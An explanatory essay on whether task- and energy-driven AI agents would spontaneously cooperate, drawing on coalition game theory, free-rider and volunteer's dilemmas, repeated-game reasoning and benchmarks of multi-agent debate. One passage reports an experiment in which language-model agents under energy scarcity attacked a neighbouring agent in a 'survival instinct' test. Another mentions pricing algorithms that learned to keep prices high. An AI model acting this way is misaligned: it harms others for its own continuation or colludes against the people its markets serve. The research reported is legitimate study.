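# Whether AI agents optimising only for task completion and energy efficiency would spontaneously form cooperative coalitions

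## The claim and the argument for it

An AI agent is a program, today usually built on a language model, that chooses and carries out actions over many steps to reach a goal. People use agents to search the web, buy things, write software and answer customers. Agents with different owners now meet online, and economists, computer scientists and AI safety researchers have begun to ask how they will treat one another. One version of the question assumes that agents have only two incentives, to finish their tasks and to use as little energy as possible. Would such agents begin to cooperate, and go on to trade and set up common rules, without anyone planning it?

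Suppose ten thousand people ask their agents on the same morning which home batteries qualify for a new subsidy. Each agent opens the same government pages, works through the same rules and usually arrives at the same list. This work is usually measured in tokens, the units of text that a language model reads or writes. If each agent uses 100,000 tokens, together they use a billion to answer one question. If one agent posted its list where the others could find it, they could skip most of the work.

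### From saving energy to a society

In a post on the online forum LessWrong on 10 March 2025, Seryakov, a former CERN physicist who was moving into research on collective AI systems, drew a large conclusion from waste of this kind. The post had no comments by May 2025, but it sets out the whole chain of reasoning in one place, and researchers at Google DeepMind later published arguments that share several of its steps.

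The argument starts from scarcity, meaning that agents together want more of a resource than there is. Computation costs money and uses electricity. The post estimated that a ChatGPT message used about 0.3 watt-hours and that users sent over a billion messages a day in December 2024, or about 300 megawatt-hours a day, and it predicted that demand would rise steeply. Developers will therefore program their agents to economise.

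An agent that tries to save energy might still work with others, because groups of language models that discuss a problem tend to give better answers than one model alone, and because checking a result usually takes far less computation than producing it. Suppose an agent needs the battery list, which takes 100,000 tokens to produce. If finding and contacting an agent that already has the list takes 20,000 tokens and checking it takes 10,000, the second agent uses 30,000 tokens instead of 100,000. But the agent that produced the list has already used its 100,000 tokens and gains nothing by passing the list on, so the argument depends on the agents being able to trade.

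In the post, agents swap data for computing power, and with millions of participants they may develop a currency and auctions. Trade requires a way to identify reliable agents, so agents rate one another and ban those that deliver junk. Most agents exist only as long as their task does, so the ratings and rules must be kept in a shared written record. The record needs protection from fraud, and the agents might build a "librarian" AI to maintain it. The result is a society with its own economy, culture and government, and none of this requires any participant to be self-aware.

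The argument involves both coalitions and institutions. A coalition is two or more agents that coordinate their actions, or share costs or results, over more than one exchange, so agents that regularly pool their results form one. Institutions are rules, norms or commitments that outlast the exchange that produced them and shape later ones, such as currencies, ratings and record-keepers. An institution is emergent only if the agents devised it themselves rather than receiving it from their environment. The post supports its claim about coalitions with figures and an experiment. For institutions it offers analogies with human history (oral tradition, medieval libraries), and this part is much more speculative.

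### Working alone as a resting point

The post also concedes that agents may never start communicating unless programmers step in, because communication itself uses resources: "Doing everything by yourself is a local energy minimum." A local minimum is a state from which every small change increases energy use, even if a state further away would use less. A lone agent that starts sending messages uses energy on each one and gets nothing back while the others stay silent. All the agents can therefore remain stuck working alone, although all would use less energy if all shared. Seryakov expects AI companies to solve this by adding an incentive to communicate, because they profit from better results and lower bills.

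That weakens the claim that the society would arise without human design. Developers first make the agents economise and then make them talk. In *Personal Agents*, a follow-up of 26 March 2025, developers also supply protocols for exchanging information and ways to verify which sources deserve trust. The follow-up says of the tools for cooperation that "all instruments for that will be provided by us."

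A society of agents could arise without anyone planning the whole if each company made its own agents more talkative to cut its own costs. But the agents' own cooperation counts as spontaneous only if the designers did not instruct it, reward it as such or build it in. Agents whose makers reward them for talking do not meet this condition, even if nobody foresaw what the talking would lead to.

### Other arguments for an unplanned economy

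Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, classify agent economies by whether someone built them on purpose and by how freely money and shocks pass between them and the human economy. The DeepMind researchers think the present course leads to a vast, accidental agent economy that is highly connected to the human one. Their reasons are that agents are spreading rapidly and that common standards such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent now let them connect to tools and to each other. They start from this assumption and do not try to prove it. They also use "spontaneous" loosely, for an economy that arises as a side effect of widespread adoption, whatever individual developers put into their agents. They recommend designing the markets deliberately before the accidental version arrives.

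*Distributional AGI Safety*, a later paper by much the same group (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to the argument from scarcity. They point out that the most capable general model costs too much for most tasks, so cheaper specialists take on those tasks and agents delegate to one another. One agent might fetch company filings, another extract the figures and another analyse the trend, and together they produce a financial report that none could have written alone. In this example an orchestrating agent hands out the work. Tomašev and colleagues say only that it is "not inconceivable" that such a system could form without one. They describe the human-made protocols as a critical enabler, and expect the network to stay sparse if connecting agents remains expensive.

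Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) word the claim most boldly, writing in *Economy of Minds* that "simple economic incentives are sufficient" for agents to organise themselves. Their agents are copies of one language model with different prompts. At each step the highest bidder among the eligible agents acts, pays its bid to the agent that acted before it, and collects whatever reward the task yields. An agent can therefore earn by leaving a problem in a state that the next agent will pay to take over. All agents pay rent, bankrupt ones are removed, and altered copies of rich ones join the population. On a set of competition mathematics problems, a population of deliberately limited agents rose from 15.9% correct to 57.0% in its best run, but the average over runs was only 43.9%. A single unrestricted copy of the model scored 51.9%.

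A useful division of labour can therefore grow out of payments. But Qi and colleagues wrote the auction, the payment rule, the rent and the bankruptcy law, and the agents did not even choose their own bids. Two other papers are more explicit about how much must be built. *Internet of Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that coalitions of agents need architectural and economic mechanisms for finding partners, coordinating and dividing rewards. In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) ask nearly the same question as Seryakov and warn that "minimal conditions do not mean a world without mechanisms." They argue that work, accounting, transfers and voting must at least be possible, and that only the agents' strategy can stay open. If they are right, some design is always present, and an experiment can only measure how much the agents add to it.

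### Objections that experiments can check

Talking uses energy. Experimenters usually model this with an energy budget, a stock of energy, compute credit or tokens that an agent spends by acting and may earn back by finishing tasks. In Zhang and Shang's worlds, an agent starts with 38 units, loses 3 a day plus 0.08 for each call to its model, earns 14, 22 or 34 for a verified task, and drops out at zero. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes a real-world counterpart, an agent whose income must cover its own inference, computing and storage. With such a budget, an agent that wastes energy is not only inefficient, as in the original argument, but may also stop running. If the objection holds, cooperation should decrease as messages take more energy relative to working alone.

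Agents can also fail to coordinate when they don't communicate. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond and colleagues (2025) trained one model on American rules for yielding to an emergency vehicle and another on Indian rules. Although the two models shared a goal, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training.

The battery example also shows why an agent may free ride, meaning that it benefits from others' work without sharing the work. Suppose that writing up the list for others takes 5,000 tokens. Each agent does best by reading what others post and posting nothing. If all of them do so, nothing is posted and each uses the full 100,000 tokens. This is a social dilemma, a situation in which each agent gains by not cooperating, though all would be better off if all cooperated. The same incentive threatens a common-pool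 resource, a stock that anyone can draw on and that overuse destroys, such as a fishery or a shared server.

*CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of language-model agents in social dilemmas, reports an average score of about 4.6 without help, rising to 9.3 when the agents play repeatedly and 8.7 when they can make contracts. These results fit the objection and also show that known remedies work on today's models. However, the researchers supplied the remedies, and for the claim about spontaneous cooperation to hold, agents would have to set them up unprompted.

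Repetition helps because a partner can later repay a favour or punish a betrayal, but an agent that exists for only one task is gone before either can happen. Seryakov's first answer to this problem was tradition, with rules passed from one generation of agents to the next. *Personal Agents* gives a better answer, which is that personal assistants that are always online will have lasting relationships with other people's assistants.

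Even so, Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, note that repeated dealings may do little to encourage cooperation if an agent doesn't care about the reputation of its continuations, the later runs that pick up where it stopped. The effect of reputation seems to vary between models. When they told models in a simulated economy that future partners would see their choices, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave more weight to the other side's credits. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 hardly changed, since it already valued most partners' credits as highly as its own.

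Scarcity may also lead agents to attack each other. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put agents with no assigned goal in a grid world where every step uses energy and an agent dies when its energy reaches zero. Agents shared when energy was plentiful. In a harsher test, two agents stood side by side with 20 units of energy each and no more to gather. GPT-4o attacked its neighbour in 83.3% of trials and two Gemini models did so in half, while Claude 3.5 Haiku gave energy away in 83.3%. Describing the scene as a game cut GPT-4o's attack rate to 16.7%.

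Those percentages are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests about six trials per model, too few for the exact rates to mean much. The experiment also gave the agents nothing to produce together. Seryakov's argument is about scarcity that agents can relieve by pooling their work, so a fair test would vary the amount of energy in a world where agents gain by working together.

The last objection accepts that agents cooperate but disputes the cause. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of people who share, bargain and keep promises. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, mention economics textbooks in particular. Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026), in *Same Method, Different Task*, go further and call such agents "predictors, not parties", because a model that learned to predict text can describe a conflict of interest without having any stake in the outcome.

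Some evidence points the same way. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) examines Llama-3-8B in the prisoner's dilemma, the standard two-player social dilemma. The tendency to cooperate was stronger in the model trained only to predict text than in the version also trained to follow instructions, so training for helpfulness cannot be its source, at least in this pair of models and this game.

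In a pilot by Downes and colleagues, agents drew on a shared stock, and taking more would have harmed nobody. Yet between 22% and 32% of the agents that had to stay solvent went bankrupt, depending on the model. The agents seem to have followed the cooperative story in the prompt rather than the actual payoffs, though Downes and colleagues say they cannot rule out other explanations. The natural test is to remove the energy incentive. If the agents still cooperate, the incentive did not cause their cooperation.

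### Three readings of the claim

People who argue about all this are often talking about different agents, and the evidence for one kind says little about another.

On the blank-slate reading, the agents begin with no language and no human examples. They learn through simulated evolution or reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and those that earn reward become more likely. Their behaviour cannot come from human text, so this is the cleanest test of the two incentives, though designers still choose the world and the reward. Something like cooperation does occur in this setting. Hadfield and Koh review pricing algorithms that independently learned to keep prices above the competitive level. One proposed explanation is that this apparent cooperation results from a flaw in their learning, because the algorithms explored too little to discover that undercutting is profitable.

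The language-model reading concerns the agents that people actually use, including what they learned from text and later training. Such an agent might cooperate because doing so helps with its own task, or because training gave it a regard for others, and Perrault and Wilder stress that the two can look identical from outside. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) shows how hard it is to separate the causes. It reports that a model rewarded only for correct answers in the right format began to question itself and switch perspectives as if in conversation. However, this happened within a single model, which had already learned from human conversations.

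On the makers reading, companies do the optimising. Developers see the bills, notice that shared work is cheaper, and build or train agents to share it. Seryakov's concession leads to this reading. Perrault and Wilder likewise expect developers to give future agents more lasting dispositions towards others, because an agent that works with little supervision will have to deal with partners whose goals only partly match its own. This reading is the easiest to believe, but it gives up the most of the original claim, because the agents' cooperation is no longer spontaneous.

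| Reading | What the agents start with | What would support it | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank slate | A world and a reward, no human text | Cooperation that develops although nothing rewards it as such | Simulated evolution, robots, reinforcement learning |
| Language model | Human text, further training, tools | Cooperation that rises and falls with the energy incentive | Simulated economies, shared resources, rule-making experiments, agents in real computer systems |
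| Makers | Whatever their developers find worth building | Savings large enough to repay the cost of coordination | Measured costs of teamwork, agents in real computer systems |

Coalition theory applies to every row of the table because it deals only with how large the saving must be, and how it must be divided, for members to stay in a group.

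## When saving energy makes a coalition worth joining

Suppose ten agents need the same result. Producing it takes 100 units of energy, checking a finished copy takes 10, and posting a message or looking one up takes 5. These figures are made up, and real teams of language models may use much more energy on messages. If every agent works alone, the ten use 1,000 units. If one agent produces the result and posts it, that agent uses 105 units and each of the others uses 15 to look it up and check it. The total is 105 + 9 × 15 = 240 units, or an average of 24 per agent.

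Sharing cuts the group's energy use by 76%, but an agent that cares only about its own task and energy will join only if its own energy use falls. It will stay only if it can't do better elsewhere.

### Dividing the saving

Coalition theorists start from a cost function, which gives the least energy each possible group would use if its members worked together and ignored everyone else. In the example, this depends only on the group's size. A group of s agents, with s at least 2, uses 90 + 15s, because every member uses 15 and the one that solves the problem uses 90 more. That is 15 + 90/s per agent, or 60 in a pair, 33 in a group of five and 24 in a group of ten. A lone agent uses 100, since it has no reason to post anything.

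This game is superadditive, meaning that any two separate groups do at least as well by merging (Airiau, 2013, *Cooperative games and multiagent systems*). When two groups merge, they need one solver instead of two and save 90 units. A lone agent that joins a group saves 85, and two lone agents that pair up save 80. According to *Coalition structure generation with worst case guarantees* (Sandholm, Larson and colleagues, 1999), the classical view was that almost all games are superadditive, because a merged group can at worst keep doing what its parts did before.

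A merger also needs a way to divide its energy use that its members will accept. The usual test is whether the division is in the core, meaning that no subgroup could use less energy than its members' combined shares by leaving and working on its own. The equal split of 24 units each passes because any smaller group would have fewer members to share the solver's extra 90 units, and so would use more energy per member.

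The core of this game also contains many unequal splits. It includes every division of the 240 units in which each agent bears at least 15 and at most 100. The upper limit is what an agent would use working alone. The lower limit arises because the other nine could serve themselves for 225, so they would lose by keeping a tenth member that contributed less than 15. If nobody compensates the solver, it bears 105 units and the split is just outside the core. The nine readers could bring it inside by giving the solver 5 units between them. For an equal split, each reader would have to give 9. The theory gives the range within which the ten can bargain but does not determine the outcome.

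Superadditivity does not guarantee that the agents can divide their earnings in a way they all accept. Airiau gives an example with three agents, in which A and B can earn 90 together, A and C 80, B and C 70, and all three 120. Only one division leaves no pair able to earn more by leaving, with 50 for A, 40 for B and 30 for C. The three pairs' earnings add up to 240 and each agent belongs to two pairs, so the trio must earn at least half of that to give every pair what it could earn on its own. If the trio earned only 110, the agents would still earn more together than any pair plus an idle third agent, but however they divided the 110, some pair would gain by leaving.

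That cannot happen in a convex game, where a newcomer adds at least as much to a large group as to a small one. The ten-agent example is convex because the second member adds a saving of 80 and each later one adds 85. So if agents can make binding agreements and outsiders get nothing, saving energy is enough reason for all ten to stay together.

### When thinking costs energy

The standard theory assumes that a group can find its best joint plan without spending anything on computation. Sandholm and Lesser dropped that assumption in *Coalition Formation Among Bounded Rational Agents* (1995) and *Coalitions among computationally bounded agents* (1997), the closest formal treatment of agents with an energy incentive. They studied self-interested agents that face hard optimisation problems and pay for computation. Such an agent stops searching when a better answer would no longer be worth the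 computation.

The value of a coalition depends on the price of computation and on how quickly the coalition's algorithm improves an answer. Sandholm and Lesser found that both factors significantly affect which coalitions are best and whether they are stable. They tested the theory on delivery routing, using real data from five dispatch centres. The problem was too large for any agent of the time to solve exactly.

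A merged group can do worse than its parts because the joint problem is harder to solve. A delivery driver can visit ten addresses in about 3.6 million different orders, and twenty in about 2.4 quintillion. No program tries them all, but the joint problem is so much bigger that two dispatch centres with limited computing power may find better routes separately than together. Sandholm and colleagues add that coordination messages also use resources, and that the agents may run out of time.

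Energy-intensive computation can therefore push agents apart if merging creates a harder problem, as with the delivery routes, or together if they would otherwise solve the same problem many times over, as in Seryakov's argument. In the ten-agent example, sharing saves energy as long as solving the problem takes more than about 15.6 units. If better models reduced that to 15 and messages and checks used as much energy as before, all ten agents would do best alone.

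Whether sharing is worthwhile depends on the cost of solving relative to the cost of communicating and checking. If electricity became twice as expensive and every cost in the example doubled, the same choices would remain best. Scarcer energy makes the choice matter more, but by itself it doesn't make an agent switch from working alone to sharing.

Coordination can also take more energy as a group grows. Suppose the ten agents don't trust one another, and each member of a group must use 2 units of energy to vet each of the others.

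| Group size | Cost per member | Cost per member with vetting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 60 | 62 |
| 3 | 45 | 49 |
| 5 | 33 | 41 |
| 7 | 27.9 | 39.9 |
| 10 | 24 | 42 |

The ten agents now spend the least energy in two groups of five, which use 410 units in total compared with 420 in a single group. But seven of them could spend less by forming their own group, leaving the other three at 49 units each and with reason to draw others away. No arrangement is in the core, because the ten always spend at least 41 units each on average, and the seven that spend the most could always gain by leaving together.

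The ten agents would each gain only about 1.1 units by leaving their two groups of five to form one group of ten. Airiau describes a looser version of the core, in which a group breaks away only if each member gains more than some minimum. If regrouping took one 5-unit message per agent, the two groups of five would stay as they are. The energy used to communicate can therefore keep a reasonably good arrangement in place, though it can also rule out a perfectly stable one. A shared list of reliable agents, of the kind Seryakov expects, would help the larger group, because each agent could consult it instead of vetting nine partners.

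Choosing partners also takes computation. Ten agents can divide themselves into groups in 115,975 ways. Sandholm and colleagues proved that searching 512 of these, about 0.44%, is enough to guarantee at least a tenth of the best possible value, and that no smaller search guarantees anything. Checking one more arrangement, in which everyone works alone, raises the guarantee to a fifth. For twenty agents, the share that must be searched falls to about a hundred-millionth, but that is still more than half a million arrangements. These figures are for agents whose abilities differ in arbitrary ways. When all the agents are alike, as in the example, only the sizes of the groups matter and the search is easy.

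### Who does the work if nobody pays

The core rests on the assumptions that members can bind themselves to contribute their share of energy and that the energy a group needs does not depend on what outsiders do. Agents on the open internet may not satisfy these assumptions. If the ten agents' notice board is public, the second one fails. An agent that spends 24 as a member of the coalition could leave, still read the coalition's posts and spend only 15.

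*Evolution in Teams* (Myatt and Wallace, 2003) describes the same temptation in teams generally, where agents outside a team have no reason to join if they already benefit from its results without contributing. As with the battery list, an agent that gets nothing in return also has no reason to post its answer, so agents would stop sharing results.

Even if posting were automatic, the agents would still have to settle which of them solves the problem. Suppose the platform posts every result and counts the energy used for posting against the solver, so that an agent uses 105 units of energy if it solves the problem and 15 if it waits and reads the result. One agent's work is enough for everyone, so each would rather that another did it, but all lose if nobody does. This is called the volunteer's dilemma.

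Suppose the answer is worth 200 units to each of ten agents, and an agent that waits in vain misses its deadline. An agent that solves the task ends up with 95 units, one that reads another's answer with 185, and one that waits in vain with −5. If identical agents decide at the same moment and all solve with the same probability, they must be indifferent between solving and waiting, which requires a 47% chance that none of the other nine solves the task. Each agent then solves it with a probability of only 8%, and 44% of the time nobody does. With two agents, each solves it 53% of the time, and neither does 22% of the time. So adding agents makes it more likely that the work doesn't get done, although one solver could serve all of them.

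Other outcomes are possible. If every agent expects only agent 3 to solve, agent 3 does best by solving, because otherwise it gets nothing. Myatt and Wallace make a similar point about established teams, whose members stay because the team would collapse without them. Such a team is hard to start when no one is contributing, because a single agent's effort is wasted if the team needs several contributors. Whether a population settles into having a working team or no contributors depends on team size, population size, the effort required, and the benefits.

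Designers can use a payment system to remove much of the difficulty. Scully and Madden (2016) write in *Promoting Cooperation and Fairness in Self-interested Multi-Agent Systems*, "Cooperation is not an intrinsic attribute of a self-interested agent". They built an auction to give agents a reason to cooperate. In their simulated market, 20 agents competed for tasks with eight parts each, and no agent could do a whole task alone. An agent could submit only one bid, but it could accept any number of other agents' proposals. Accepting proposals raised its chance of belonging to the winning group, while inflating its price lowered that chance. Agents that held out for the best-paid parts or padded their prices did worse over time. The agents pursued selfish goals, but Scully and Madden designed the rules that made cooperation the best way to achieve them.

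### Whether it is worth looking

Readers also take a risk, because they don't know in advance whether anyone has posted the solution they need. Looking uses 5 units of energy whether or not the agent finds a match. Checking a match uses another 10, and solving the problem without one uses 100. If the probability of a match is p, an agent that looks can expect to use 5 + 10p + 100(1 − p) units. This is less than the 100 it would use without looking only if p is greater than 5/90, or about 5.6%.

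The threshold rises quickly with the energy needed to search. If finding and contacting another agent takes 20 units, as in the battery example, a match must exist at least 22% of the time. Wrong answers also raise the threshold. If a board always has an answer but a check sometimes shows it to be useless, an agent spends 15 units before it knows whether the answer is good, so more than 15% of the answers must be good.

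In a large population, though, agents have reason to look even when posts are rare. In a group of ten, each agent has reason to look once the others each post with a probability of 0.6%. Among ten thousand agents with the same question, one post in about 175,000 opportunities is enough. A rare accident, or one agent inclined to share, could start everyone looking. If all the agents are selfish and never post, nobody gains by looking, however many agents there are. The main shortage in a large population is therefore likely to be of agents willing to post rather than agents willing to look.

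### Teams without contracts

An agent either posts an answer or doesn't, but in many kinds of joint work a member can do a little less than its share. *Non-Cooperative Dynamics of Multi-Agent Teams* (Axtell, 2002) examines such teams without binding agreements. Each agent decides how much of its stock of effort to put into the team, and values both its share of the team's output and the effort it saves. These two motives are close to the incentives to finish tasks and save energy, and the model allows either to be stronger.

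In Axtell's main case, output grows with the square of the total effort, so two agents together achieve four times as much as one. He suggests that joint effort might have increasing returns because people often achieve more together than they would separately, and because sellers often give discounts for large orders. The discounts led him to imagine "roving bands" of software agents that join up to bargain with online sellers.

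Axtell proved that every such team has exactly one equilibrium, a set of contributions that no agent would want to change on its own. He also showed that members contribute less there than would be best for all of them. The shortfall depends on how the team divides its output. By Axtell's equations, ten identical agents that value output and saved effort equally would all be best off if each put in 67% of its effort. If the team rewards members in proportion to their contributions, each puts in 52%. If it shares half the output equally, each puts in 39%, and if it shares all of it equally, only 17%. *The Emergence of Firms in a Population of Agents* (Axtell, 1999), an earlier version of the model, divides all output equally. Equal sharing matters for teams of AI agents because it is often hard to tell who contributed what.

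If a team pays out equal shares, or any mixture that includes them, there is also a size above which it can't stay at its equilibrium, even though the equilibrium still exists. In the equal-shares case just described, an agent cuts its own contribution by a third of a unit for every extra unit the others put in, and raises it by the same amount for every unit less.

Suppose each member of a ten-agent team contributes one unit less than the equilibrium amount. Each sees that the other nine are nine units short in total and raises its own contribution to three units above equilibrium. Each then sees an excess of 27 units and drops to nine units below. The swings triple at every step until the agents reach the limits of what they can contribute. In a team of three, the same initial shortfall makes each agent overshoot by only two thirds of a unit, and the disturbance dies away. For these agents,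 a team of four is the dividing line between swings that grow and swings that die away.

In this model, the largest stable team is smaller when agents care more about saving effort. The wish to save energy can give them a reason to join a team, but also a reason to do less once they are in it. With equal shares, the limit is 2/(1 − θ) members, where θ, between 0 and 1, is the weight an agent puts on output and the remaining weight is on saved effort. For agents that care nine times as much about output as about effort, θ is 0.9 and the limit is twenty. For agents that care four times as much about effort as about output, the limit is between two and three.

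Teams nevertheless grow past the stable limit. The identical agents above are best off in a team of four, the largest stable size, but a fifth agent still does far better by joining than by working alone. Axtell simulated a million agents with random preferences, all starting alone. From time to time, an agent reconsidered its effort, compared its team with another picked at random, and moved if it would gain. Teams formed, attracted members, outgrew their stable size, filled with free riders and broke up. No team was stable, but the distribution of team sizes settled into many small teams and a few huge ones, much like the sizes of firms in real economies.

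So selfish agents can form coalitions without contracts, and these can last for more than one exchange, but not indefinitely. But Axtell's agents cannot punish free riders. They react to the team's total effort in the previous period, keep no record of who did what and do not consider the future. Free riding is harder when agents remember one another.

### Meeting again

Suppose the same ten agents face a new shared problem every day and take turns at solving it. If one of them cheats, the others stop letting it read their posts. Cheating saves the agent some energy today, and on each later day it has to solve for 100 what it could have read and checked for 15, so it loses 85. Cooperation can hold if

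energy saved by cheating now ≤ expected number of later meetings × loss at each.

If each meeting has a probability δ of being followed by another, the expected number of later meetings is δ/(1 − δ). A 50% chance gives one later meeting on average, and a 90% chance gives nine.

The smallest way to cheat is to solve the problem and not post the answer, which saves 5 units. It takes an average of only 5/85, or about 0.06, further meetings to make that a bad idea. An agent that skips its turn because another member will step in saves much more, since it pays 15 instead of 105. To deter it, the agents must expect about 90/85, or 1.06, further meetings, so the chance of meeting again must be slightly above one half. (When the cheat's own turn would have come round again, being shut out costs it nothing, but at these odds that is too far off to matter.)

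These requirements are modest for a personal assistant that deals with the same partners every day, but a single-task agent cannot meet them. Cooperation also requires that the agents not know which meeting will be their last. If they know, they have no reason to cooperate at that meeting, so nothing they do at the one before can affect it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier meeting.

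The others must also remember who cheated and recognise the cheat when it returns. If they recognise it only half the time, its expected loss is halved and the required number of later meetings doubles, to about 2.1. Airiau points out that in an open system one agent can use several names, or several agents can pose as one, and nobody may be able to tell. A cheat that can freely return under a new name loses nothing.

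Finally, the group needs a punishment it is willing to carry out. Shutting out one member raises the average energy use of the remaining nine only slightly, from 24 to 25 units a day. On a public board, they cannot shut anyone out and can only threaten to stop posting altogether. That would make each of them use 76 more units a day, so a cheat may doubt that they would do it.

Meeting again makes cooperation possible without making it certain. Working alone remains an equilibrium alongside the cooperative one, whatever the value of δ.

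### What talk can achieve

Agents that can send messages might agree to cooperate. Game theorists call a message cheap talk if sending it uses almost no resources and doesn't bind the sender. Whether such a message helps depends on whether the sender would have an incentive to do what it announced.

In a pure coordination problem, the agents want the same thing and only have to choose the same way to get it. Suppose two agents want to swap results and can use either of two notice boards. If one writes that it will use the first board and the other believes it, the first board is the best choice for both, so the message needs no enforcement. The driving models that followed American or Indian rules for an emergency vehicle faced this kind of problem, because they shared a goal and lacked only a common convention.

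A promise to post a result is different because the sender gains if the others believe it and post their own results, whether or not the sender keeps its word. When its turn comes, posting still uses 5 units and brings the sender nothing in return. An honest agent and a cheat would both make the promise, so a selfish listener learns nothing from it. Agents that care only about their own tasks and energy therefore cannot solve a social dilemma through talk alone.

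The volunteer's dilemma lies in between. If agent 3 announces that it will solve the problem, and the others believe it and wait, agent 3 does best by solving it, since otherwise it misses its deadline. But every agent would rather announce that it won't solve it. The ten agents can settle who solves it with a simple convention, such as taking turns, starting with the lowest-numbered agent. Agents that meet repeatedly can also warn one another about cheats, if the listeners can check the accusations.

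### When the two incentives are enough

On the figures used here, the goals of finishing tasks and saving energy are enough to make an agent share results in one simple case, without any bargain. An agent may need the same result again in a later run but have no memory of the first. Posting the answer for its own later use takes 5 units of energy now and saves 85 if it needs the answer again, so posting saves energy on average if the chance of that is above about 6%. This only requires the agent to count the energy of its later runs as its own. On a public board, other agents can read the answer too, without using any of the first agent's energy. They would then have a reason to start checking the board.

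An agent that won't need the answer again needs something in return for posting it. The others can compensate it with a binding transfer. If the nine readers contribute equally, any total from 5 to 90 units puts the arrangement in the core. Alternatively, the agents can take turns if they expect to meet about once more on average, recognise one another, remember who cheated and can exclude cheats. Either way, solving must take clearly more energy than finding and checking an answer, and the energy used for coordination must not grow too fast with the size of the group.

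The two incentives do not supply payment systems, lasting names or shared records, so either designers must provide them or the agents must build them. Building them is again work that benefits every agent but that each would rather leave to another. Suppose a payment system would take 500 units of energy to set up. The ten agents together would recover that on the first task, since sharing saves them 760 units. An agent that built the system alone and saved 76 units per task would need seven tasks to recover the energy. It would have reason to build the system only if it expected to be around that long or could charge the others for using it. Agents with only these two incentives could in theory create an institution this way, but an agent with a single task to finish would not start one.

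## What teamwork costs in computation

Seryakov's claim that language models do better in groups relies on an experiment by Du, Li and colleagues (2023), reported in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. They gave the same question to three copies of gpt-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model. Each copy answered alone, then read the other two answers and wrote a new one. Accuracy rose from 67.0% for one copy to 81.8% for the group on sums with six numbers, from 77% to 85% on school maths problems, and from 63.9% to 71.1% on exam questions from many subjects.

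In some debates, all the copies started with wrong answers and still ended with the right one, so the discussion did more than pick out the most common initial answer. But each of these tests had only about a hundred questions, and the margins of error were 2 to 5 points.

Du and colleagues acknowledged that debate takes more computation, but they gave no token count. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) gives a formula that measures a debate's computation in samples, where one sample is a single model reading the question and answering it once. Three copies that each answer twice use six samples. In the second round, each copy also reads the other two copies' answers, which adds six readings. If the question is much shorter than the answers, each reading adds nearly as many tokens as a sample. The debate therefore used between 6 and 12 times the tokens of one copy answering once.

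A fairer comparison would be with one model that answers the question 6 to 12 times and picks its most common answer. Du and colleagues tested this kind of vote, but with only three answers. It scored 69.0% on the sums and 81% on school maths. Debate's 4-point lead over the vote in school maths is within the margin of error. Its 13-point lead on the sums is harder to dismiss, although the vote used only a quarter to a half as many tokens.

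### Comparisons at equal budgets

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined nine published studies to see what each team was compared with. Teams beat a single answer from one model in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these the lead disappeared when the team was compared with a vote over several answers. On average, teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower than baselines that used a vote or a matched budget. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so this average may be less favourable to teams than the literature as a whole.

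One of the nine, by Choi and colleagues, isolates the effect of discussion. Across 14 pairings of a model with a test, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, a vote among five answers 74.7%, and a debate among the same five agents 71.5%. The debate began with the same answers that the vote counted, so the discussion used extra tokens and made the result less accurate.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment had a similar result. Five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, debated 250 hard exam questions for three rounds. They used 19,571 tokens per question and got 56.7% right. A vote among 16 separate answers used 13,982 tokens per question and got 58.1% right. The debate used 40% more tokens, and the difference in accuracy is within the noise.

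A single agent can also use more computation by thinking for longer. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared one agent with five team designs on questions that require combining several facts. Each side had the same budget of thinking tokens, the text a model writes for itself before it answers. The single agent was best or statistically tied for best at every budget except 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning. With 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0%, a debating team 38.0%, and a team that split the question into parallel parts 34.2%. These gaps are small, but the budget leaves out the prompts that every team member has to read, so the comparison favours the teams.

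Tran and Kiela explain the result with a theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality. A message is made from its sender's information, so it cannot hold more information about the answer than the sender had and may hold less, while a single agent keeps everything. This argument assumes that one agent can see all the material and use it well. In practice, models miss things in long or cluttered texts, and Tran and Kiela predict that teams can catch up in those cases.

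### Gains and losses by task

Agents that act over many steps have more chances to divide the work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task. It compared one agent with four team designs: three agents that work separately before their results are combined, three agents under an orchestrator, three agents that debate, and a hybrid of the orchestrator and debate designs.

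| Task | Success of one agent | Relative change with a team, worst to best design |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19% to +2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% to −39% |

In financial analysis, one agent can read the news while another goes through company filings and a third looks at operations. The orchestrated team raised success from 34.9% to 63.1%. In Minecraft, each step depends on the one before. A lone agent looks up a recipe, moves the ingredients and crafts the item. The orchestrated team assigned one agent to the recipe, which takes a single look-up, and another to the inventory, which all the agents could already see, so only the third agent did necessary work.

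The teams seem to have had larger budgets than the single agent, although Kim and colleagues describe the budgets as matched. A single agent could take at most 10 steps, while the three debaters could take 27 between them and the orchestrated agents 45. On average, the single agent took about 7 turns and these teams took 26 to 28. Some of the gain in finance may therefore come from extra work that a single agent could also have done.

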